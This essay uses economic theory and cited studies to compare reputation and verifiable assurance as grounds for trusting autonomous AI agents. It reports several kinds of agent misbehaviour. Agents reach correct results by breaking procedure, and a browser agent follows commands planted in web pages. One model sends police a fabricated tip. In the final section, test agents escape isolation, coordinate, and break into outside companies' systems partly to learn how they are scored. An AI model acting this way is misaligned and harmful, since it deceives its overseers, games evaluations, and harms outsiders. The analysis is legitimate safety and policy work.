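# Reputation versus verifiable assurance as grounds for trusting autonomous AI agents

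## What a deployer cannot see when it chooses an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools or acting on other systems, with little supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and complete tasks on the web. An organisation that deploys an agent usually cannot tell how safe it is, so it relies on the reputation of the firm behind the agent or on evidence that people outside that firm can check. Buyers have long relied on both when sellers know more than they do, and economists have learned a good deal about when each one works.

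Suppose an online furniture retailer wants an agent to handle returns by reading customers' messages, looking up their orders, applying the returns policy, and issuing or declining refunds. The retailer has narrowed the field to two products, Alder and Birch. They cost the same, both demonstrations went well, and both sales pages carry the same data-security badges. The retailer cannot see how differently the two were built. Alder's builder capped the refunds the agent can issue without approval, tested it with several hundred hostile messages, and reruns those tests whenever the underlying model changes. Birch's builder only wrote a decent set of instructions before releasing it.

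Three parties are involved in any such purchase, though one firm may fill more than one role. The developer trains the model, the builder turns it into an agent product, and the deployer (here the retailer) uses and relies on that product. OpenAI is both developer and builder of ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and its customers configure them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that almost all of them run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Alder and Birch may well share a model, in which case the developer's reputation does not help the retailer choose between them.

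### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and colleagues, 2011) gives clothes and wine as examples of the two. It credits Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with adding credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using them. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

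Most products mix the three, so it makes more sense to sort an agent's qualities than the agent itself. Before signing, the retailer can check the agent's price, whether it connects to the order system and whether it has an approval setting. After a few weeks, the retailer will know how fast the agent works, how many cases it closes and whether customers find it rude. The retailer may never learn whether the agent would give another customer's address to a persuasive stranger, or whether it would follow the returns policy when a shortcut gives the same refund. Safety falls mostly in this last group.

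Serious failures are rare, so a trial can easily miss them. Suppose Alder badly mishandles one case in 10,000 and Birch one in 1,000, and the retailer tries each on 500 cases. Alder gets through its trial without a serious failure about 95% of the time, and Birch about 61%. More often than not, neither agent fails seriously, and the retailer learns almost nothing about a tenfold difference in risk.

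Other weaknesses go unnoticed until somebody exploits them. Staufer and colleagues describe how security researchers in 2025 got Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, to carry out commands planted in web pages. A Comet user who had not been attacked would have had no reason to suspect the weakness. Even when a loss appears, its cause can be hard to trace. If the retailer's refunds creep upward, the cause may be the model, the builder's instructions, the retailer's own settings, or a run of dishonest customers. Good records would narrow this down, but only 10 of the 30 products in the Index give users a detailed trace of what the agent did.

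The last difficulty is that an agent can return a fluent, well-formed answer that is false and give no sign of doubt. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, calls this failure "confident-wrong" and gives the example of a tidy contract summary that mixes up which party indemnifies which.

An agent can reach the correct result by breaking procedure, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". On retail and airline tasks, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were of this kind, as were more than three-quarters of those of a model from the French developer Mistral. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score on a customer-service benchmark, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. For web agents working under a written policy, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation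 of AI agents* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a violation. These rates depend heavily on how strict the rules are, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so they should not be read as failure rates for agents on sale today. They do show that a correct result reveals little about whether the agent followed procedure. If an agent refunds the right amount to the right person without checking who was asking, the customer is satisfied and the accounts are correct, but the same habit would let a thief collect a refund.

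A retailer could still catch many skipped checks by keeping full logs and paying someone to read them, which would make safety partly an experience quality rather than purely a credence quality. But reading every log costs money, and a retailer that re-examines every return by hand loses most of its reason for buying an agent.

### How careless sellers drive out careful ones

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that hidden quality can change which goods are on sale. In his example, a used car's owner knows from driving it whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them.

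The same thing can happen to returns agents. Suppose half the products on the market resemble Alder and half resemble Birch. A careful agent is worth 100 to the retailer, counting the losses it prevents, and costs its builder 80 to supply. A careless one is worth 40 and costs 20. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, and the buyer and seller would split a gain of 20 on each sale.

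Since they cannot, a buyer will offer at most the average value:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

Alder's builder cannot cover a cost of 80 with a price of 70, so it leaves the market. Buyers realize that the remaining agents are careless and lower their offers to 40, at which Birch's builder still makes money. Trade continues and no buyer overpays, but half the possible gains from trade are lost. Nobody can buy a careful agent, even though buyers would pay more than it costs to make one.

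Whether careful builders can stay in the market depends on their share of all builders. If that share is *q*, buyers will offer up to 40 + 60*q*, which covers the careful builders' cost of 80 once *q* reaches two-thirds.

In Akerlof's own, harsher version, no cars are sold. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average quality is then *p*/2, which buyers value at only three-quarters of *p*, so they refuse to buy. They would refuse at any other price for the same reason.

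Akerlof's argument depends on sellers knowing the quality of what they sell. When he assumed instead that buyers and sellers were equally ignorant, trade resumed at a price reflecting average quality. An agent builder that rents its model from another company may likewise have only a vague idea of how its product behaves under attack. Such a builder wouldn't withdraw a good product because the price is too low, since it doesn't know the product is good. But it does know how much it spent on testing, which can create a different problem.

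Economists call the departure of the careful builders adverse selection, the tendency of worse sellers to come forward when buyers cannot see quality. Moral hazard concerns what a seller does rather than what it is, and means the temptation to take less care when others cannot see the care taken. Suppose three-quarters of builders are careful, so that buyers offer 85 and Alder's builder earns 5 on each sale. If it quietly drops the hostile-message tests and the approval limit, its cost falls to 20 and it earns 65. Every careful builder has the same incentive. If enough of them cut care to push the careful share below two-thirds, the rest can no longer cover their costs, and moral hazard has turned a healthy market into a lemons market.

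The two problems call for different remedies. A thorough inspection before purchase would distinguish Alder from Birch, but it would not stop Alder's builder from cutting its tests the following month. As Mittal points out, a provider can also swap the model behind an agent without changing the description, so the retailer may be running a different product from the one it inspected. This kind of change in behaviour is called drift.

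Mittal argues that markets in which agents advertise their skills to other agents already have the structure of a lemons market. The argument is theoretical and includes no data on sellers leaving or prices falling. How well the model fits depends on how much buyers can find out, and there is evidence about that.

### What is public about 30 real agents

Staufer and colleagues tried to record everything that companies disclose about the leading agents. They kept 30 of the 95 candidates they found through AI-assisted searches. To qualify, a product had to pursue complex goals with little supervision, choose its own tools, make real changes in its environment and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skill. Finally, it had to be important, which meant that it drew heavy public interest, or that its developer was worth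 at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several industry transparency or safety initiatives. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, five are browser agents, and 13 are enterprise platforms, where a retailer would probably look for an agent to handle returns.

Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Each author took a group of fields across every agent to keep the coding consistent, and at least one colleague reviewed every entry. The team used only public information and ran no experiments on the agents. Companies had four weeks to send corrections, but the team received substantive comments on only four agents.

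Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent inside a closed-off environment), the kinds of risk evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. The team found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 safety entries across the 30 products. The share was highest for enterprise platforms, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. The team found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and nothing on outside testing for 23.

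Only four products came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Four may be an overcount, because the Index's sample entry for Claude Code rests largely on a section about agentic misuse in the system card (a developer's published safety and evaluation report) for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluation of the agent matters to a buyer because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its memory and the limits its builder sets, and a test of the model alone covers none of these. Staufer complained in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) that many developers treat safety as dealt with once they have reported on the model, and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it.

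A blank entry means only that the team found nothing public. A builder may test hard and publish nothing, as Alder's builder does. A blank under known incidents may even be good news, and benchmark scores have as much to do with ability as with safety. The 56% therefore measures what an outsider can find out, and is little evidence of how many agents are unsafe. But the retailer is an outsider, and its whole problem is that it can't find out more.

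The badges on the two sales pages don't help much either, because a builder can earn them all without testing whether its agent follows a returns policy. Of the 30 products, 25 document some compliance standard, most often one for information security. An example is SOC 2, in which an auditor reports on how a service company protects data. HubSpot also reports that an outside firm did penetration testing (a staged attack to look for security holes) on Breeze, but it gives neither the method nor the results.

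The 2025 edition is still the latest on the AI Agent Index website. It covers the period up to December 31, 2025, so it misses nearly a year of new products and documents. There is little sign that disclosure was improving on its own before then. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, reports that model developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates them on dozens of indicators, had fallen.

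### Two answers to the same problem

Akerlof ended with a list of institutions that arise when buyers cannot see quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by refusing to buy that product or anything else sold under the name. Licences and diplomas let a third party vouch for a skill that the customer cannot assess.

The brand name works through reputation, which here means what buyers believe about a seller from its past conduct, and the future business the seller would lose if they thought less of it. If Alder comes from a firm with 10,000 other customers, the retailer may reason that such a firm would not risk losing them all to save money on testing. The retailer can reason this way without knowing anything about the agent, which makes reputation both attractive and weak as a basis for trust. Verifiable assurance is evidence about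 a particular agent or firm that someone other than the seller can check, such as a test report, an audit, a certificate, or a signed record of which software is running. This evidence bears directly on how Alder and Birch differ.

Assurance still requires trust. Akerlof observed that a body which certifies others must itself be credible, and Mittal asks whether an independent evaluator merely moves the problem from the seller to the evaluator. Mittal answers that evaluators should publish tests that others can rerun, so that a false report risks exposure, but concedes that when a test costs too much to repeat, the buyer must again take somebody's word. If Alder's builder gives the retailer a favorable report, the retailer still has to believe that the tester ran the tests it describes, ran them on the version now for sale, and would have reported a failure.

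## How the prospect of future sales keeps a firm careful

Suppose Alder's builder has 10,000 customers and makes a profit of $1,000 a quarter on each. If it dropped the hostile-message tests and customers found out and left, it would lose $10 million a quarter for as long as the business would have lasted. Those future profits work like what economists call a bond, a deposit that the builder forfeits if customers catch it skimping.

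Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. They left out courts and enforceable contracts and assumed that managers care only about money, so nothing else could keep the firm honest. They found that this fear can be enough, but only if customers pay more than the product costs to make. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached the same conclusion by asking what stops a seller from cutting quality and profiting before buyers notice.

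### When skimping pays

A firm earns a profit of *π* each period. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the firm multiplies each future profit by *δ*, a number below 1, for every period it has to wait. It can save *s* by skimping on safety once. If it does, customers find out with a discovery probability of *q*, and then all of them leave for good.

If the firm is always careful, its profits are worth

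π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ)

If it skimps once, it gets π + s straight away. With probability 1 − q nobody finds out and business continues, which is worth δπ/(1 − δ) today. With probability q it earns nothing more. Skimping is therefore worth

π + s + (1 − q) × δπ/(1 − δ)

The value of being careful can also be written as π + δπ/(1 − δ). Cancelling what the two have in common, the firm stays careful if

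s ≤ δqπ/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the firm's future profit multiplied by the chance of losing it. With π = $10 million a quarter, δ = 0.95 and q = 0.5, the future profit is worth $190 million, so the firm will turn down any saving below a limit of $95 million. The limit is the same for a firm that plans to skimp every quarter, provided the saving doesn't change, because it faces the same choice each time.

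For an AI company, *π* is the profit it would lose if its customers left, which may be very different from the profit in its accounts. Klein and Leffler count only what a firm could not recover by selling its assets. A company that can rent its chips to someone else loses little on them when customers leave, but it can't recover the money it spent making its name known. A company that loses money today may still have a large bond if it expects to profit later. If the builder's profit grew by 3% a quarter, the limit would rise from $95 million to about $228 million.

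The saving *s* includes testers' wages and the computing that tests use. The largest part may be the time saved, since a builder that delays a launch to finish testing can lose customers to a rival. That would make *s* jump in quarters when a competitor is about to release a product, and the condition has to hold in every quarter, not just on average. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes this point with a borrower whose investments pay well in some periods and badly in others. Running off with the loan is most tempting in a bad period, so lenders may have to lend less then, even to someone they would fully trust if returns were steady.

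The discount factor *δ* reflects interest and the chance that the business will close. A quarterly interest rate of 2% and a 3% chance of closing each quarter give a *δ* of about 0.95. If the builder were more likely to close and *δ* fell to 0.9, the limit would drop to $45 million.

A known closing date is worse. Suppose everybody knows that a buyer will take over the builder next spring and retire Alder. In the last quarter the builder has no future sales to lose, so customers expect it to skimp and refuse to pay for care. The builder then has no future sales to protect in the quarter before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the present. Klein and Leffler point out that the prospect of future sales can still keep a firm careful if customers know that it will close some day but not when.

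Finally, the bond shrinks in proportion to *q*, and an even chance of discovery each quarter is generous for faults that rarely show.

### Why customers have to pay extra

If the firm sells at cost, *π* is zero, and so is the right-hand side of the condition, no matter how patient the firm is or how alert its customers are. The firm then gains from any lapse that saves it money. Klein and Leffler showed that this holds even if every customer hears about every lapse, because a firm that makes no profit on its customers loses nothing when they leave. Customers who understand this will pay only for the quality they can check in advance. To get anything better, they must pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money".

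Shapiro worked out the size of the premium in a 1980 draft. If a good product costs *c* to make, the worst one on sale costs *c₀*, and *r* is the interest rate per period, the price has to be

p = c + r(c − c₀)

In the earlier example, a careful agent cost 80 and a careless one 20, so skimping saves 60. A *δ* of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3% a quarter. If customers always noticed skimping after one quarter, a premium of 3.2 would keep the builder careful. If they had only an even chance of noticing, the premium would double to 6.3, which matches the result from the condition above. If they always noticed, but only after a year, it would be 13.7. Shapiro names safety features among the qualities that buyers struggle to judge even after purchase, and for which they must pay more.

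The retailer may not think the premium worth paying. Either agent would leave it a gain of 20 if sold at cost. Alder is worth 100 to the retailer, so at a price of 86.3 it leaves a gain of only 13.7, and Birch at cost is the better buy. A careful agent at that price would have to be worth more than 106.3 to compete. Klein and Leffler expected buyers to pay for assurance mainly where bad quality would hurt them most. They cite the American aspirin market of the 1970s, where generic brands had 7% of overall sales but only 1% of children's aspirin sales. A retailer might pay the premium for Alder to handle home addresses but use the cheapest agent it can find to tag product photographs.

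A lasting premium ought to attract new firms until the profit disappears. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer must first sell careful work at the price of careless work, since nobody has reason to trust it yet, and the later premium only repays that early loss. Klein and Leffler's firms compete away the profit by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as expensive signs and celebrity endorsements. Customers learn little about the product from a celebrity, but they can see that the firm has spent money it will recover only if they keep coming back. A builder that offers months of free use is making the same kind of investment. A high price alone is much weaker evidence, because the firm may simply have high costs.

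### What weakens the threat

The $95 million limit assumes that customers leave forever and never blame a careful firm by mistake. In practice, customers come back, and they sometimes blame careful firms. Even Alder mishandles one case in 10,000, and Cabral observes that no seller would survive if buyers left for good after every breakdown. In Cabral's model, buyers stay away for a while and then return, which spares honest sellers but also weakens the penalty for cheating. If Alder's customers all came back after a year, the limit would fall to about $18 million. If they instead left for good but had a 5% chance each quarter of wrongly abandoning a careful builder, the limit would be about $44 million, because care would do less to keep customers and the business would be worth less to begin with.

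Firms still have some incentive to be careful when customers judge quality imperfectly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that even with credence goods, better firms ended up with more customers because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others.

A firm may also be able to start again under a new name. Klein and Leffler assumed that it could not. Cabral allows it and finds that the bond then fails unless a new name is expensive to establish. With an even chance of discovery and the same *δ*, the builder will resist a saving of $20 million only if re-establishing itself would cost at least $42 million. A small firm that sells an agent built on somebody else's model may be able to do so for much less.

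The prospect of future sales is also a weaker restraint on software firms because they can expand quickly. A firm that means to cheat will want to sell as much as it can before customers notice. Klein and Leffler calculated that, at an interest rate of 5%, some premium will keep firms honest as long as a cheat can't expand its output by more than 20 times. Few factories could expand that much, but a builder can sign up customers for an agent much faster than a manufacturer can add machines. The builder has to pay for the computing each customer uses, and it may have to cut its price to find so many buyers. Still, Klein and Leffler doubted that brand names would work where a cheat can expand cheaply. Their extreme case was money, since printing more of it costs almost nothing.

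### Learning what kind of firm it is

The argument so far assumes everyone knows that the firm cares only about profit. In practice, customers also wonder what kind of firm they are dealing with. Some builders would test thoroughly even if skimping were more profitable, and others test thoroughly only when it is profitable. Cabral uses "trust" for the expectation that a seller will do something and "reputation" for the belief that it is a certain kind of seller, although economists often use "reputation" for both.

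Suppose customers initially think that one builder in five is principled. A principled builder gets through a quarter without an embarrassing incident 95% of the time, and an opportunist that skimps gets through one 50% of the time. After one clean quarter, Bayes' rule raises the probability that a builder is principled from 20% to 32%, and after four clean quarters it reaches 77%. An incident in the first quarter would instead have cut the probability from 20% to about 2%. An opportunist therefore gains by behaving well for a time, so that customers think it is principled.

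Kreps and Wilson (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) used this idea to explain why firms protect their reputations even when they know their dealings will end. In their standard example, a chain has shops in many towns and faces one potential rival in each town in turn. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market would, so everyone expects it to give way in the last town, and therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. But if rivals see even a small chance that the chain's owner enjoys a fight, an ordinary owner has reason to fight early so that later rivals stay unsure which kind of owner they face.

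In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmström (1999) applied similar reasoning to managers whose talent is unknown, even to themselves. Employers set pay by past results, so a manager works hard to look talented. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, but they would still take weaker results as a sign of less talent, so the manager can't ease off. As the record grows, each new result matters less. If what employers know at the start is worth one year of results, the first year's results get half the weight in their estimate of the manager's talent at the end of that year, while the tenth year's get one-eleventh at the end of theirs. The incentive to work hard eventually disappears unless talent keeps changing.

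By Klein and Leffler's argument, established firms have the strongest reason to be careful because they have the most to lose. Holmström's argument implies the opposite, that newcomers have the strongest reason because they still have to prove themselves. A deployer who trusts a firm for its long, settled record is therefore relying mainly on the future profit the firm would lose by being careless, and should ask whether that profit is still large.

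Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that an opportunistic firm can't keep a reputation for being principled indefinitely if customers see only noisy signs of its conduct. In their model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once. The opponents think the long-lived player may be a committed type that always acts the same way, and they see a public signal that depends partly on that player's action and partly on chance. If an ordinary player would gain in the short run by departing from the committed type's behaviour, the opponents eventually learn which type they face.

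Once customers are nearly certain that a builder is principled, they put one more ambiguous incident down to bad luck. The builder can then skimp a little with almost no damage to its reputation, so sooner or later it does, repeatedly. No single lapse is enough to expose it, but the incidents add up and customers work out that it isn't principled. If they could see its conduct directly, the first lapse would expose it, and fear of that could sustain its reputation indefinitely.

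The theorem concerns the long run and sets no date by which a reputation must fade. A patient firm may profit from its reputation for years, and Cripps and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that such a firm can do very well when its profits are counted from the start. Even customers who have learned that a builder is an opportunist may still trust it to be careful to protect its future sales, though they no longer have any other reason to trust it. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something continually renews customers' doubt about what kind of firm they are dealing with, such as changes in the firm itself. AI companies change quickly enough to create plenty of doubt, but the same changes make their past conduct a poorer guide to their future conduct.

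Customers can learn about a seller quickly when they see results. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate that after 25 transactions on eBay, buyers could classify a seller correctly more than 95% of the time. But an eBay buyer knows whether the parcel arrived and what was in it, and most deployers know less than that about an agent's safety.

### What online reviews did to chains

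If customers rely on a brand name because they lack information, the name should lose value when they can get that information elsewhere. Online reviews provided a test in the 2000s by letting people look up individual hotels and restaurants. Before that, a traveller in an unfamiliar town knew little about its hotels but might have stayed at other branches of the same chain many times. Hollenbeck argues in *The economic advantages of chain organization* that chains may ease the lemons problem by turning one-off visits into repeat business.

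Hollenbeck (2018), in *Online Reputation Mechanisms and the Decreasing Value of Chain Affiliation*, followed 5,265 Texas hotels from 2000 to 2015, using monthly revenue from state tax records and 1.44 million reviews from TripAdvisor and Priceline. Because chains may have had better locations, Hollenbeck used the 663 hotels that joined or left a chain to compare each hotel's revenue with and without the chain's name. On average the name added about 25% to revenue per available room, or roughly $170,000 a year for an 80-room hotel.

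That advantage fell from 31.8% in 2000 to 19.3% in 2015. This is a drop of about two-fifths, although the paper's abstract puts it at over half. It was steepest where travellers had probably known least:

| Market | Chain advantage in 2000 | In 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Small towns and rural areas | 25% | 6.9% |
| Mid-sized cities and suburbs | 33.4% | 13.7% |
| Centres of large cities | 34.5% | 25.9% |

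The advantage also fell by about 12 percentage points for one- and two-star hotels, but much less for hotels with more stars, where loyalty schemes may matter more. Independent hotels earned more as their reviews accumulated, while chain hotels did not. To check that reviews caused this, Hollenbeck used two increases in TripAdvisor's minimum review length, in 2009 and 2012, which were made for reasons unrelated to demand for Texas hotels. He got similar results.

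The study covers one industry in one state, and hotels choose when to join or leave a chain. No hotel's official star rating changed when it switched, which makes it less likely that hotels were overhauled at the same time. But a chain provides operating procedures and often a booking system as well as a name, and travel changed in many ways over those 15 years. Hollenbeck attributes the decline at least partly to reviews, which seems about right.

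In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Luca measured how Yelp ratings affected the revenue of restaurants in Seattle. The data covered 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). Yelp rounds each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so two nearly identical restaurants averaging 3.24 and 3.26 appear with 3 and 3.5 stars. By comparing revenue on either side of such thresholds, Luca could separate the effect of the rating from that of the food. An extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9% for independent restaurants but had no effect on chains, which lost market share as Yelp spread.

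*Learning from the Crowd* (Anderson and Magruder, 2012) used the same kind of comparison for restaurant reservations and found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out more often. There is some doubt about how Luca fitted the data. *Good Reviews are Good for Business*, in Mother Jones, points out that the fitted lines slope down between thresholds, as if better ratings hurt a restaurant until they were rounded up. The finding about market share is weaker still, because it doesn't rest on the rounding, and other things may have hurt Seattle's chain restaurants.

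Both studies measure what customers will pay for a name, and neither shows that chains took more care. Hollenbeck did find that revenue at chain hotels came to depend more on the hotel's own rating and less on the average rating of its chain, so each hotel had more to lose from its own lapses. Reviews could have this effect because guests can tell whether a room is clean. Few users can tell whether an agent checks a caller's identity, so star ratings may do little to replace the builder's name, and buyers may keep paying for that name whether or not the builder deserves it.

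### When a deployer can rely on the name

The retailer has good reason to trust a firm with 10,000 customers only if most of them would hear about a lapse and leave. If only one in ten would, the limit falls from $95 million to $9.5 million. Whether customers leave also depends on the kind of lapse. They might leave a builder whose agent leaked addresses but hardly care if it refused refunds to people who were owed them, so the retailer should rely on the builder's reputation only to guard against failures that would drive customers away.

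The builder must also expect to profit from those customers for years and have no easy way to start again under another name. The retailer can learn something about this from the builder's age, prices and finances. A venture that sells below cost and hopes to be bought soon has little future profit to lose, even if it is well known.

The retailer should then compare the bond with what the builder would save by skimping. Retesting the agent on several hundred hostile messages after a model update costs little, so a builder with $95 million at stake has strong reason to do it. Holding back a launch for six months while a rival takes the market may cost the builder more than the bond is worth. Reputation is therefore better evidence that a builder will do routine checks than that it will delay a launch when a rival is competing for the market.

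The builder also has to know how to be careful. Fear of losing customers gives it a reason to look for weaknesses, but won't help it find a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. All of this depends on *q*, which the retailer can't look up.

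## When harm is rare, hidden or falls on outsiders

Alder's builder would turn down any saving below $95 million because it had $190 million of future profit to lose and an even chance each quarter of losing it if it skimped. Few safety faults come to light that easily. If the discovery probability is 1%, the limit becomes

0.01 × $190 million = $1.9 million

The builder then has no commercial reason to pay for a safety measure that costs $5 million a quarter.

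The probability can be this low even when people pay ordinary attention, because several things have to happen before customers leave. Suppose the missing safeguard has a 20% chance of causing harm in a quarter. If it does, there is a 50% chance that someone notices the harm, then a 50% chance that they trace it to the builder, and then a 20% chance that customers hear about it and care enough to leave. The chance of all four happening is 1%.

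Suppose the harm costs its victims $200 million when it happens. With a 20% chance of that each quarter, their expected loss is $40 million, eight times the price of the measure, yet the builder comes out $3.1 million ahead by skipping the measure. Because the builder can't lose more than all of its customers, its calculation would be the same if the harm were $20 billion, unless the greater damage also made discovery more likely.

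### When the victims are not customers

Whether customers care depends partly on who is hurt. People who read that a firm cheated its customers may expect to be next, but they have less to fear if it polluted a distant river. Economists have looked for this difference in share prices using event studies, which estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market and measure how far they depart from that pattern when bad news arrives. If shares that usually match the market fall 2% on a day when it rises 1%, the abnormal return is −3%. Subtracting fines and compensation from the resulting loss in the company's market value leaves an estimate of the business that investors expect it to lose.

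Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, applied this method to penalties that British financial regulators imposed between 2001 and 2011. The regulators usually announced nothing until a case was over, then published the offence and the penalty together. British investors rarely sue after such announcements, so the legal cost was clear from the first day. Of 341 cases, 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of these, after dropping cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was still undecided or something else might have moved the share price.

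Over the three days around the announcement, the abnormal return averaged −1.68%. It averaged −2.62% in the 26 cases where the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. In the 14 cases where the firm had harmed outsiders, it averaged +0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the whole sample, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines.

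The sample of 14 cases is small, and the published figures imply a margin of error of a little over two percentage points. The study therefore can't rule out a modest penalty for harming outsiders, although the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Also, half of the 14 cases were failures to report transactions properly, which few customers would find shocking.

Pollution has more obvious victims. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and shares fell by an average of 1.69% over the two days around the first report of an allegation. The researchers could find the fines or damages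 for 148 cases. Once they set aside cases that first came to light at settlement, lost reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, too little to distinguish from zero. Earlier work by the same team put the share at over 90% for fraud, where the victims do business with the firm.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the pollution result and then repeated the study on newer data. Share prices fell less than in the original study, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average. These studies measure what investors expected rather than what customers did, but they all find that the market's reputational penalty is much smaller when a company harms people who don't buy from it.

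An agent can easily harm such people. Suppose the retailer's returns agent breaks into a courier's computer system to confirm that a parcel has arrived. The refund is correct and the shopper is pleased, but the courier may never learn who was responsible. *Safe, as They See It*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), describes a real case from ordinary use rather than a security test. An Anthropic model that was supposed to carry out example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness tip about a killing, but a spam filter caught the tip.

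Polluting a river doesn't make a factory's paint any worse, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's system to finish a task might do the same to its deployer. Customers may therefore react more strongly to an agent's harm to outsiders than the pollution studies would predict, provided they see the risk to themselves.

### Racing for the market

A builder that may not have the same customers next year has less reason to protect their trust. Suppose Alder's builder thinks a new rival has a 16% chance each quarter of permanently taking its market. Its discount factor drops from 0.95 to about 0.8, which reduces the value of its future profit from $190 million to about $40 million. It will then resist savings of up to about $20 million if the chance of discovery is 50%, but only up to about $400,000 if the chance is 1%.

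One might object that winning a race brings a far larger business, which the builder would be foolish to endanger. But a larger prize also makes it more costly to fall behind. Suppose the winner takes everything. A builder that skips six months of testing has a 50% chance of winning, and one that does the testing has a 40% chance. If customers discover that the winner skimped, with probability *q*, it loses the whole prize. Skimping pays when

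(1 − q) × 50% > 40%

which holds for any *q* below 20%. The size of the prize cancels out, so even an enormous future business won't make the builder careful if customers are unlikely to find out.

The builders might all prefer that everyone did the testing, since their relative positions would then be unchanged. That may be part of the appeal of agreements to slow down together. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing the development of the most advanced AI, so that safety and security research could keep up.

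### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, it emerged that AI agents from four leading developers had broken into other companies' computer systems. All of the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a developer or its contractor asks a model to attack a practice target to see what it can do. In the cases OpenAI and Anthropic described, the tests were not sealed off from the internet, even though this was necessary because the models ran without the usual safeguards on released products.

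In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to get online and exchange messages on an improvised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

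Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said an autonomous AI system had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on July 20, after an internal alert the day before, and disclosed it on July 21. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent get online without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realize how far the problem went. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. In a separate statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

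OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. In the most serious, a model got into a database and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It later found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

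Meta's case became public in August, when the technology news site The Information published an exclusive, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Gold (2026) reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson had confirmed the incident and blamed an error by the testing firm Irregular. In September, the Wall Street Journal revealed that Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular had run that test too, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, and the models reportedly took no information.

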